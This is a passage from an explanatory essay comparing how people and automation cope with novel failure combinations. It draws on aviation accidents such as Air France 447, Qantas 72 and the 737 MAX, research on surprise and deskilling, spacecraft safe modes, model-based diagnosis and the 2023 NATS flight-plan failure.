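The choice of faults could easily decide the result. The machine's designers might choose problems that it can solve, while pilots might choose ones that reward experience. An independent team could make the test fairer by drawing combinations at random from a long list of faults and unusual conditions, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The team would then remove any combination that the checklists, the crew's training or the machine's design already covered. Famous accidents would be poor choices, because pilots study them and a machine-learning system may have been trained on the reports.

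Each crew should see a combination only once, since it wouldn't be new the second time. For the same reason, researchers would have to erase anything the machine learned from a trial before using that combination again. They should pick crews at random from an airline's roster rather than invite volunteers or test pilots. Most sessions should contain no failure or only a familiar one, partly because pilots react differently when they expect trouble. Researchers could also use these sessions to measure how often people and machines turn a harmless situation into a dangerous one, as the TransAsia crew did with a manageable failure.

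The researchers should choose the measure of success beforehand, for example whether everyone on board would have survived. Otherwise they might judge a response by how ingenious it was instead of whether it worked.

A small study can be enough to detect a large advantage for people or machines, but it can't rule out a modest one. If people succeeded in 80% of trials and the machine in 70%, researchers would need about 290 independent trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 90% and 50%, they would need about 17 in each group.

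The hardest problem is that a simulator reproduces only the effects its programmers have included. After United 232, engineers had to reprogram a DC-10 simulator to make it behave like the damaged aircraft. An independent team can choose faults that neither the crew nor the machine's designers have considered, but the simulator may still omit the physical link that would make a real combination dangerous. Computer services are easier to test because engineers can build a working copy of the real system and break it.

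## When do people fail to adapt, and does automation make it worse?

People usually have to improvise just after something has surprised them, when it is hardest to think clearly. For example, Air France Flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009 after a fault that lasted about a minute. Engineers already knew about the fault and the airline had a procedure for it, but the crew never worked out what was happening to their aeroplane.

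### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the ocean floor. At 2:10 a.m., the captain was resting and two copilots were flying through cloud near the equator at 35,000 feet.

The aeroplane measured its airspeed with three *pitot probes*, small tubes that face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked all three. The measured speeds dropped suddenly and disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control did the same a few seconds later. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a *stall*. An aeroplane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to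 lower the nose to recover.

The copilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, took the controls. The aeroplane had begun rolling to the right, and he moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, while pulling it back. Within seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees, and the aeroplane was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which it could do at that height only by losing speed. The other copilot, who had more than twice as much experience, noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

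Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began, with a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", but nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall before the crash. The copilot applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The aeroplane reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. It hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, and everyone aboard died.

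By then the original fault was long over. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds or so without the copilot's inputs and found that the aeroplane would have rolled gradually but kept roughly the same pitch and height. Somebody would eventually have had to level the wings, but until then leaving the stick alone would have been safer than what the copilot did.

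### Why the crew missed the stall

The automation made the problem harder to recognise. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no cockpit message identified this as the fault. The display listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The *flight director*, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the aeroplane, disappeared and came back several times. At one point it was set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and while the stall warning sounded the bars still indicated a climb, though a slower one. The BEA thought the copilot had probably followed them.

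The stall warning later became misleading. The computers rejected their readings of the wings' angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning could not sound without those readings, so it stopped when the stall was at its deepest. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

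He may also have believed that they were flying too fast. The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, and pilots learned to associate vibration with overspeed as well as with a stall. Nearly a minute after the continuous warning began, he said he had the impression that they had speed, then reduced the thrust to idle. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, he could fit several clues into a wrong explanation. But the BEA reconstructed this from what he said and did, and the recorders can't show what he was thinking.

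The confusion on Air France 447 was fairly normal, but the sustained climb set the flight apart. The BEA compared 17 events in which other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse, rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and often thought the stall warning made no sense. But they generally held the aeroplane's attitude or descended. On another flight, in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up to 13 degrees, then pushed it down strongly when the stall warning sounded, and their height varied by less than 600 feet.

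Engineers had foreseen the loss of all speed readings, and Airbus had begun replacing the type of probe involved, so the accident is not a clear example of a novel failure combination. But the situation was new to the copilots. The simulator exercise in which they had practised unreliable airspeed a few months earlier was set in a climb shortly after take-off, and some Air France pilots recalled that it produced no warning messages. If trained people can fail to recognise a fault they have practised because it looks different, we should expect them to have at least as much trouble with one that nobody has thought of.

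More broadly, the BEA concluded that the aviation industry had assumed a crew would first steady the aeroplane, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. A single moment of confusion can defeat both steps, so they are not separate defences. The BEA called this a "common failure mode", much as an engineer might describe two pumps that share a power supply. A second pilot also adds less protection if the same event confuses both pilots.

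### Startle and surprise

Investigators often blame such mistakes on "startle", a word that covers two different reactions. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) defines *startle* as a mainly physical reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, and *surprise* as the reaction to information that doesn't fit what a person expected. For example, a fuel reading that slowly falls for no apparent reason can surprise a pilot without startling them, and a bang can startle someone who knew it was coming.

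Startle and surprise also last different lengths of time. The startle reflex, with its blink and tensed muscles, is over in about a second, but its after-effects take longer to fade. In a 1970 laboratory experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, a sudden loud noise disrupted people's control of a tracking task mostly in the first few seconds, and they had largely recovered within half a minute. Surprise has no fixed duration because it lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits.

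Startle may therefore explain the copilot's first abrupt movements on Air France 447, as the BEA suggested, but it is less likely to explain what he did a minute or two later. By then the bigger problem was probably that he still had not worked out what was wrong, although each new alarm may have added to the stress.

Landman and colleagues describe the search for an explanation in terms of a *frame*, the set of connected knowledge that a person uses to interpret events. A pilot on a quiet cruise has a frame in which the aeroplane is flying level and the instruments are right. When something contradicts this frame, the pilot has to find another before choosing an action. This takes effort and often requires knowledge-based reasoning, which stress makes harder.

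### Practised emergencies in an unpractised form

Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether airline pilots could apply their training to emergencies that didn't look like the ones they had practised. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), they put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies that pilots practise regularly, such as a stall. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they do in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form.

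Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills leave out recognising the emergency. A pilot who knows the next exercise is an engine failure practises only the response. On TransAsia 235, for example, the crew responded to an engine failure by shutting down the engine that was still working.

The experiment doesn't isolate surprise very well, because a problem in an unfamiliar form may be harder even for a pilot who expects it. Landman and colleagues also pointed out that Casner's team hadn't reported checking how surprised the pilots were.

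They designed their own experiment to separate the two. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from stalls and other unusual positions, and then each flew the same stall twice. In one run, the researchers told the pilot that a stall would come. In the other, they pretended to begin a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, and asked the pilot to look away and rate any motion sickness just as the stall started. Half the pilots flew the surprise stall first. The researchers then checked the recordings against four steps based on the official recovery procedure.

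| Step | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic thrust first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose before making large roll corrections | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot completed more of the steps when surprised than when not surprised. The biggest drop was in lowering the nose first, the step that matters most in a stall. Pilots also took 4.1 seconds to respond when surprised, compared with 2.0 seconds otherwise, though some of that delay came from looking away.

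But all 20 pilots recovered safely in both runs, and the difference in average altitude lost was fairly small: 1,693 feet when they were surprised and 1,508 feet when they expected the stall. These results show that surprise makes people worse at applying a procedure they have just practised but doesn't make them helpless.

It's hard to say whether pilots would do worse in a real emergency. The pilots in the experiment had rehearsed stall recovery within the hour and reported about the same anxiety in both runs, so it probably understates the effect of real danger. But they were alone, whereas an airline pilot has a colleague who may notice a mistake.

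### Error probabilities for unfamiliar tasks

Engineers often use HEART, the *human error assessment and reduction technique*, to estimate the probability of human error in risk calculations. Williams introduced it in 1986. The analyst chooses the generic task that best matches the job, and each generic task has an error probability. This is 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences, and 0.02 for a routine, highly practised and rapid task.

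The analyst then adjusts this starting value, P₀, for conditions that make errors more likely:

P = P₀ × [(m₁ − 1)a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)a₂ + 1] × …

Here m is the largest effect a condition can have, and a is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of that effect applies. For a shortage of time, m is 11. If the analyst sets a at 0.4, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability for the routine task rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

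Taken literally, 0.55 means that people get a hurried, unfamiliar task right a little less than half the time. But Williams based the values on a review of human-factors research, not on a count of real attempts to handle unforeseen states. The stated range for this task is 0.35 to 0.97, so the success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 65%. In a validation exercise published by Kirwan and colleagues in 1997, only about 70% of estimates from HEART and two similar methods came within a factor of ten of the observed error rate. HEART also rates one task at a time, while a crew may have several chances to notice and correct an error. The 0.55 is a useful warning against assuming that people will cope, but it isn't a measurement we can compare with a machine's success rate.

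The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a much more optimistic assumption. The aircraft's MCAS system could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, and it acted on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the movement, begin to counter it within about four seconds, and use an existing procedure if it continued. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, which would also set off a false stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The crews of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019 faced all of these together and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit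 had met the same fault, switched off the electric control of the tail, and landed safely.

### How automation can erode skill

Besides causing trouble during an emergency, automation can leave operators less skilled before one begins. Bainbridge's explanation starts with how people control a process by hand. An experienced operator who wants to change a temperature makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the temperature moves smoothly to the new value. A beginner overshoots, then corrects too far the other way.

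The experienced operator's sense of how far to move a control, and when, fades without practice. Suppose that the cooling plant's automation has run the pumps and valves for two years, and the operator suddenly has to take over. The sequence might go like this:

1. The operator opens a valve too far, and the temperature drops too low.
2. The operator closes it too far, and the temperature swings back up.
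3. The operator can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the valve movements.
4. Correcting the swings takes up time and attention that the operator needs for finding the original fault.

The operator is also likely to take over only when something is already wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

Reasoning skills also fade. To invent a response, an operator has to remember how the plant works, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge thought that people develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the results, so a classroom course isn't a good replacement. Many operators of automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand, and there was already concern that the next generation wouldn't have the skills these plants relied on.

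Watching the automation doesn't keep the operator ready either. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Having them write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Good automation can also hide a fault that develops slowly. If a filter in the cooling plant clogs, a controller might keep the flow normal by opening a valve a little wider each day. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the flow starts to fall.

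Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they watched automation control it.

Air France 447 is a better example of a new generation never learning a skill than of pilots losing one. The BEA found that neither copilot had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude, since the autopilot normally does this. They also had little recent practice at landing. In the previous six months, one had made 9 landings in 204 hours of flying and the other 16 in 368 hours.

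### Do pilots and doctors lose skill?

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested whether practice affects manual flying. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who fly fewer approaches, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than total flying experience.

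This is good evidence that practice matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots would get little practice at landing even if they flew every cruise by hand, because each flight lasts so long. They also weren't assigned to long-haul flying at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the manual and mental skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots performed routine and unusual tasks with varying levels of automation. Their hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

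This is the more worrying result for novel failures, because working out what is happening in an unforeseen situation is a mental task. But the researchers tested each pilot at only one stage of their career, so we can't tell whether the pilots had lost these skills or had never been very good at them. The two studies don't really conflict, since a pilot may fly less precisely than a colleague and still fly acceptably.

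Unlike the pilot studies, a study of doctors compared performance before and after automation was introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

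A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did more examinations in the second period (1,382, up from 795, including those with the AI), and hurried doctors might miss more. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI marking suspicious areas, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. Finding adenomas is a familiar task, so the study provides only indirect evidence about how people respond to something new.

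Even if automation reduces skill, it may prevent more accidents than it causes. Suppose that operators without automation face 100 emergencies and fail in 20% of them, causing 20 accidents. Automation then halves the number of emergencies to 50, but the operators lose practice and fail in 30% of them, so there are 15 accidents instead of 20.

But accidents from novel combinations increase if the automation prevents only familiar emergencies. If 10 of the original 100 emergencies were novel and all 10 still occur, the expected number of accidents from them rises from two to three. Automation could therefore improve the overall safety record while making people worse at handling novel combinations, which is their job according to the old argument.

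### What training can repair

Trainers can give people more practice at flying or running a plant by hand. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or having them use a simulator if that wasn't feasible. The most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice on the job.

Practising for unknown faults is harder, because nobody can program a simulator with a fault they don't know about. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead. A trainer can choose a rare fault that is new to the trainee, who then has to solve it from the information available. By contrast, in the airline exercises that the BEA criticised, pilots more or less knew what was about to fail, so they could not be startled and did not have to work out what the problem was.

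A simulator experiment at Delft tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated small aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them hardly knew. They all practised engine failures and rudder failures separately, in 14 short runs that took about half an hour in total. Ten pilots learned beforehand what would fail and repeated similar runs one after another. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the order of the runs and varied details such as the wind and the timing of the failure. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

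Then both faults occurred on the same flight. The right engine began to lose power while the aircraft was accelerating along the runway, and its thrust fell to 40% over 20 seconds. Later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, strong thrust from the good engine would roll the aircraft faster than the pilot could correct it. The pilots had not practised landing in this state. They could land by keeping their speed up, or by using little power and descending steeply.

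Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four others in the second group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group added power when they lost control, which made things worse.

The test came close to a novel failure combination for these pilots. It also gives a success rate, which accident reports can't, because it counts both successes and failures. That rate depended heavily on how the pilots had trained, but with only ten pilots in each group, the true difference may be much smaller than the measured one. The pilots also flew alone and without checklists. They took the test straight after practising, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

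Other research on training is encouraging, though less dramatic. Werfelman describes a study by Gillen in which 40 two-pilot crews flew a startling scenario at either low or high altitude. Crews that had been briefly trained to handle startle flew better than those that hadn't.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues tested whether pilots who ignore alarms during practice learn to ignore them in flight. Half of their 40 airline pilots flew into each stall themselves, past the early warnings, before recovering. The other half started each exercise with the warnings already active and had to recover at once. In a surprise stall afterwards, the groups reacted about equally fast, so the experiment found no sign that letting a stall develop in practice teaches pilots to respond late. Pilots who had let the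 stalls develop tended to lower the nose more gently and were slightly better at telling real stalls from false ones, but both differences could have been due to chance.

It is less clear whether training can prepare people for surprises in general. The Delft researchers included a second test, unrelated to engines or rudders. After take-off, the displayed airspeed slowly dropped below the true speed, and the pilots had to work out that the indicator was wrong. Varied practice made no clear difference. In both groups, pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average. The varied practice had apparently taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, which helped with a new problem of that kind but not with a faulty speed reading.

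## What can conventional automation do about a state nobody foresaw?

Fitts and colleagues argued in 1951 that a machine is only as flexible as its designers made it. This is still true of conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote and doesn't learn new ones from examples. But one rule can cover situations its author never imagined. For example, the cooling plant's automatic cutoff for the chemicals responds to any loss of cooling as long as the thermometer works.

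### Stopping without a diagnosis

The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is a fallback state of this kind. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core while several separate channels measure pressure, temperature and other conditions. If the readings on enough channels pass their limits (often two out of four), the protection system cuts the current to the magnets. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. The system can work without identifying why the pressure rose, and the rods also fall if the magnets lose power.

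Engineers can design a fallback state, such as a reactor shutdown, without foreseeing what will trigger it, but they still have to foresee what the system will need afterwards. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. That heat is about 7% of full power at shutdown and still more than 1% an hour later. At Three Mile Island, the control rods dropped within eight seconds, but about half the core melted. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

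Spacecraft can often wait much longer. When the onboard computer detects a problem it can't handle, it puts the spacecraft into *safe mode*, which typically works like this:

1. It stops the planned activities and switches off equipment that isn't essential.
2. It turns the spacecraft so that the solar panels can charge the batteries.
3. It points an antenna towards Earth.
4. It waits for instructions.

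Spacecraft enter safe mode fairly often. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post about research from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the chance of entering safe mode within 200 days at 60%. Pujari, a researcher at Georgia Tech, writes that the database behind that research contains 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft.

Those two numbers put a lower limit on the survival rate. Each spacecraft has only one last entry into safe mode, so at most 21 of the 240 entries can have ended a mission. The spacecraft must have survived the other 219, or 91%, because it later entered safe mode again. The true figure is probably higher, because a spacecraft's last safe mode may not have ended its mission. But this isn't the survival rate for all serious faults, since the database can't include a spacecraft that failed before reaching safe mode.

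Safe mode also leaves most of the diagnosis to engineers on Earth. It keeps the spacecraft alive while they work out what happened, which may take days. Juno entered safe mode during its 71st close approach to Jupiter in April 2025 and had returned to normal by 10 April, according to SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025). An interruption matters more for a spacecraft with electric engines, which push so gently that they may have to run for months. Mission planners therefore want to know how often a spacecraft will enter safe mode and how long it will take to recover, and Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) built statistical models of both.

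Entering a fallback state can also be the wrong response. In 2006, Mars Global Surveyor's computer wrongly detected a jammed solar panel and turned the spacecraft to a supposedly safe position that exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, the spacecraft lost power, and NASA never regained contact. The failure began with an error in commands that people had sent months earlier.

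Some systems can't stop safely. A spacecraft that is braking to enter orbit around a planet will fly past if its engine shuts down, so designers often have the computer carry on through faults that would normally trigger safe mode. An airliner has to keep flying until it lands. Airbus therefore uses a more limited fallback, in which the flight computers switch to a simpler set of rules, called a control law, when they detect that their data may be unreliable. *Normal law* includes protection against stalling. *Alternate law* drops some of the protections, and in *direct law* the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly. This keeps the computers from acting on bad data, but it gives the pilots an aircraft with fewer protections just when something has gone wrong, as happened on Air France 447.

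### Diagnosis from a model

A machine can also diagnose some combinations of failures that nobody listed. In *model-based diagnosis*, engineers describe how each part behaves when it works and in each kind of failure, and how the parts connect. A program then looks for the most likely set of faults that would explain the readings.

Suppose that the cooling plant has such a program. The first pump is on, the flow meter reads normal, and the tank is heating up. The model gives each broken part a probability of 1 in 1,000 and an unusually hot batch of chemicals a probability of 1 in 10,000, all independent. The program might proceed like this:

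1. **Predict.** If everything were normal, the temperature would be steady. It isn't, so at least one assumption is wrong.
2. **Search.** A hot batch would explain the readings by itself. So would a stuck meter together with either a half-shut valve or a failed first pump, but each of those pairs has a probability of only 1 in a million. The hot batch is therefore about 98% likely.
3. **Test.** The program starts the second pump to check the meter, as an operator might.
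4. **Update.** The reading doesn't move. A hot batch can now explain everything only if the meter is also stuck or the second pump hasn't started, and each of those combinations has a probability of 1 in 10 million. The chance that the meter is stuck rises to about 95%.

The program didn't need a description of the valve and the meter failing together, because it built that combination from separate descriptions of the two parts. This contradicts the claim that machines can't handle any novel combination of failures.

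The program still depends on its model. If the engineers described the valve only as fully open or fully closed, the program might diagnose a fault in the first pump instead of the valve, although starting the second pump would still be a sensible response. Some diagnosis programs give every part an extra "unknown" state in which it may do anything, so they can infer that a part is misbehaving in a way nobody described. But they may still miss a physical link that isn't in the model.

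NASA tested this approach in space in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. One component planned activities, another carried them out, and a third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults from a model and looked for ways around them. Engineers fed the program false signs of trouble to see what it would do:

- When an electronics unit appeared to have failed, it reactivated the unit.
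- When a sensor gave false information, it recognised the reading as unreliable and ignored it.
- When a small thruster for turning the spacecraft appeared to be stuck off, it switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster.

These were good responses, but NASA had chosen the faults and tested similar ones on the ground. The experiment shows that model-based diagnosis can run a real spacecraft, but not how often it succeeds on novel combinations of faults.

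Remote Agent also had an unplanned fault. On the second day, it failed to switch off the main engine on schedule because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. This happened only if certain steps occurred in an unlucky order, and it had never happened in ground tests. Livingstone couldn't help because its model described the spacecraft's equipment, not Remote Agent's own software. People on Earth stopped the experiment, found the error, and then ran a shorter test that met the remaining goals. The error was partly foreseeable, since NASA researchers had found a very similar one two years earlier while checking another part of the program mathematically.

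### Landing with engine thrust

Sometimes a machine can keep control without finding out what broke. After United 232, whose crew had steered with the throttles, NASA engineers led by Bill Burcham developed a computer system to do the same. They tested it on an F-15 fighter and then on an MD-11, a three-engined airliner derived from the DC-10. On 29 August 1995, the test pilot Gordon Fullerton landed the MD-11 using only engine thrust for control.

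The system works by *feedback*, measuring the result of each action and using it to choose the next. The pilot turns one knob to set how steeply the aircraft should descend and another to set its direction. The computer compares these settings with the aircraft's actual path. If the aircraft is descending too steeply, the computer adds thrust, and if the nose is already coming up, it adds less. To turn the aircraft right, it gives the left engine more thrust than the right one. It repeats these steps many times a second, so it can damp the slow cycle of climbing and sinking that the United pilots had to anticipate by feel.

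NASA flew the system for about 25 hours and made three landings without using the normal controls. In some of those landings, the system followed the airport's landing beam while the pilot left the controls alone. The engineers also tested it at altitude with all three hydraulic systems turned off. They needed only new software for the MD-11's existing computers.

This was a big improvement on working the throttles by hand, which had not let pilots land reliably in the simulator trials after United 232. In 2003, however, after a missile cut all the hydraulics on a DHL cargo plane near Baghdad, the pilots worked the throttles by hand to return to the airport and land on a runway. All three people aboard survived.

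The MD-11 tests are weaker evidence that a machine can improvise than they seem, because NASA had six years and the United crew's example to work from, while the crew had to think of steering with the throttles during the emergency. But NASA's system doesn't depend on why the hydraulics failed, so designers can plan for the loss of control surfaces without listing every possible cause, such as an exploding engine or a missile. The tests also don't show whether the system would have saved United 232, because the MD-11 was undamaged, whereas the DC-10 kept pulling to the right. No airline has put the system into service, so the next crew to lose all its hydraulics will probably have to work the throttles by hand.

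A fixed feedback rule can fail if damage greatly changes how the aircraft responds. *Adaptive control* deals with this by estimating the response in flight. In a very simple version, the controller assumes

y = b × u

where u is how far it moves a control, y is how fast the aircraft then rolls, and b is the strength of the response. Suppose that b is normally 4 degrees per second for each unit of control. To roll at 8 degrees per second, the controller applies 2 units. After some damage, it tries 2, 3 and 1 units and measures roll rates of 2.2, 2.8 and 1.0. The value of b that best fits these measurements is

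b = (2 × 2.2 + 3 × 2.8 + 1 × 1.0) / (2² + 3² + 1²) = 13.8 / 14 ≈ 1

The control now has about a quarter of its former effect, so the controller applies 8 units instead of 2. It can do this without identifying whether the wing is bent or part of the control surface is missing.

Some limits on this kind of adaptation don't depend on what its designers foresaw. If the control can move by only 5 units, the aircraft can't roll faster than about 5 degrees per second, whether a person or a computer is flying. The controller also can't estimate b without moving the control, and a gust of wind during that movement can make the estimate wrong. Adapting badly can be worse than not adapting. In 1967, an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive control system entered a spin at very high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the aircraft then began to pitch up and down rapidly.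 The system should have weakened its corrections to stop the oscillation but didn't, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

### One flight plan from Los Angeles

On 28 August 2023, a fallback state kept British air traffic safe but disrupted journeys for more than 700,000 people. NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, uses a program to convert incoming flight plans into a form that its controllers can use. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped this program:

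1. The program correctly found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, and then looked for where it would leave.
2. European software had added extra waypoints, which are named positions along a route. The program accepted an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan, so it correctly rejected the first two candidates.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
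4. The program now had a flight that left the UK long before entering it. It concluded that the data might be corrupt and disconnected itself, so that controllers would not receive false information.
5. The backup system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software, so the backup could not protect against this common-cause failure. NATS and its supplier told the review panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures.

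NATS couldn't stop, because aircraft were already on their way. It had four hours of stored flight data, which was going out of date. People were a poor substitute for the program, even though the work was routine. Staff could type in about 60 flight plans an hour, while the program typically handled about 800 at busy times. NATS therefore limited departures, and the disruption caused no safety incidents. It estimated that matching 80% of the program's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, and thought they would make too many mistakes.

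They were needed to find the fault, but that took hours. The timeline below comes from the investigation report by NATS.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The flight plan arrives and both systems stop. |
| 08:59 | Engineers on site try restarting the software. |
| 09:06 | They call a specialist, who helps remotely from home. |
| 10:12 | The specialist and the duty manager agree that a full restart is necessary, which the specialist must do in person. |
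| 11:47 | The specialist arrives after a slow drive. Several full restarts fail. |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its own expert on the system. |
| 12:39 | The expert calls the manufacturer. |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer has the problem message moved to a separate queue. |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes. |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last flight restrictions. |

The restarts failed because another system was holding the flight plan in a queue until it received confirmation that the program had processed the plan. Each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the other system sent the same plan again. Both were working as designed. NATS's engineers knew each system well, but the manufacturer better understood how the two worked together.

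The manufacturer isolated the message in 19 minutes, before anyone knew why it had caused the failure. That solved the immediate problem, but a simple rule might have done the same. For example, the program could have set aside any plan that had already stopped the main system. NATS objected that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was faulty or many, and its supplier worried about losing messages that later ones might depend on. These are good reasons not to discard a plan silently, but they count less against holding it and alerting an engineer. The panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan, and the supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should not have received it.

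The failure is a good example of a novel combination, since it needed both a software fault and an unusual flight plan. NATS counted six conditions that all had to hold, and the program had processed more than 15 million earlier plans without meeting them together. Six is also the largest number of conditions behind any of the software failures that Kuhn and colleagues collected. NATS may be right that this combination was extremely difficult to predict, but its own design guide had described how to handle duplicate waypoints, and the supplier accidentally left that logic out of the code. Testers could have caught the omission by checking the code against the guide, without having to guess the six conditions.

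### Qantas 72

The air traffic software stopped when its data made no sense, but automation can also act on false data. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard was cruising at 37,000 feet when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The official account is the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft had three units that each measured speed, height and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle gets too close to the point where the wings would stall, the flight computers lower the nose. One unit began sending brief false readings, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. It was probably labelling one measurement as another, but investigators never found out what triggered this.

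The computers were supposed to ignore such spikes. They normally used the average of the first two units' angles, and checked both against the third. If one of the first two differed too much from the others, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next reading without checking it properly. A single spike therefore did no harm, but a second one got through if it came exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended. The second spike in this case was a false angle of 50.6 degrees, which gave 26 degrees when averaged with the other unit's normal reading. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

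The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he returned it to its cruising height. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes after the first. The computers then switched to alternate law, and the captain flew by hand to an airport at Learmonth.

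The captain stopped relying on his own speed and height displays because they were fluctuating while the others were steady. The computers had failed to do this. But the crew never found the cause, and constant false warnings distracted them. They diverted mainly because people were seriously hurt and the aircraft might dive again.

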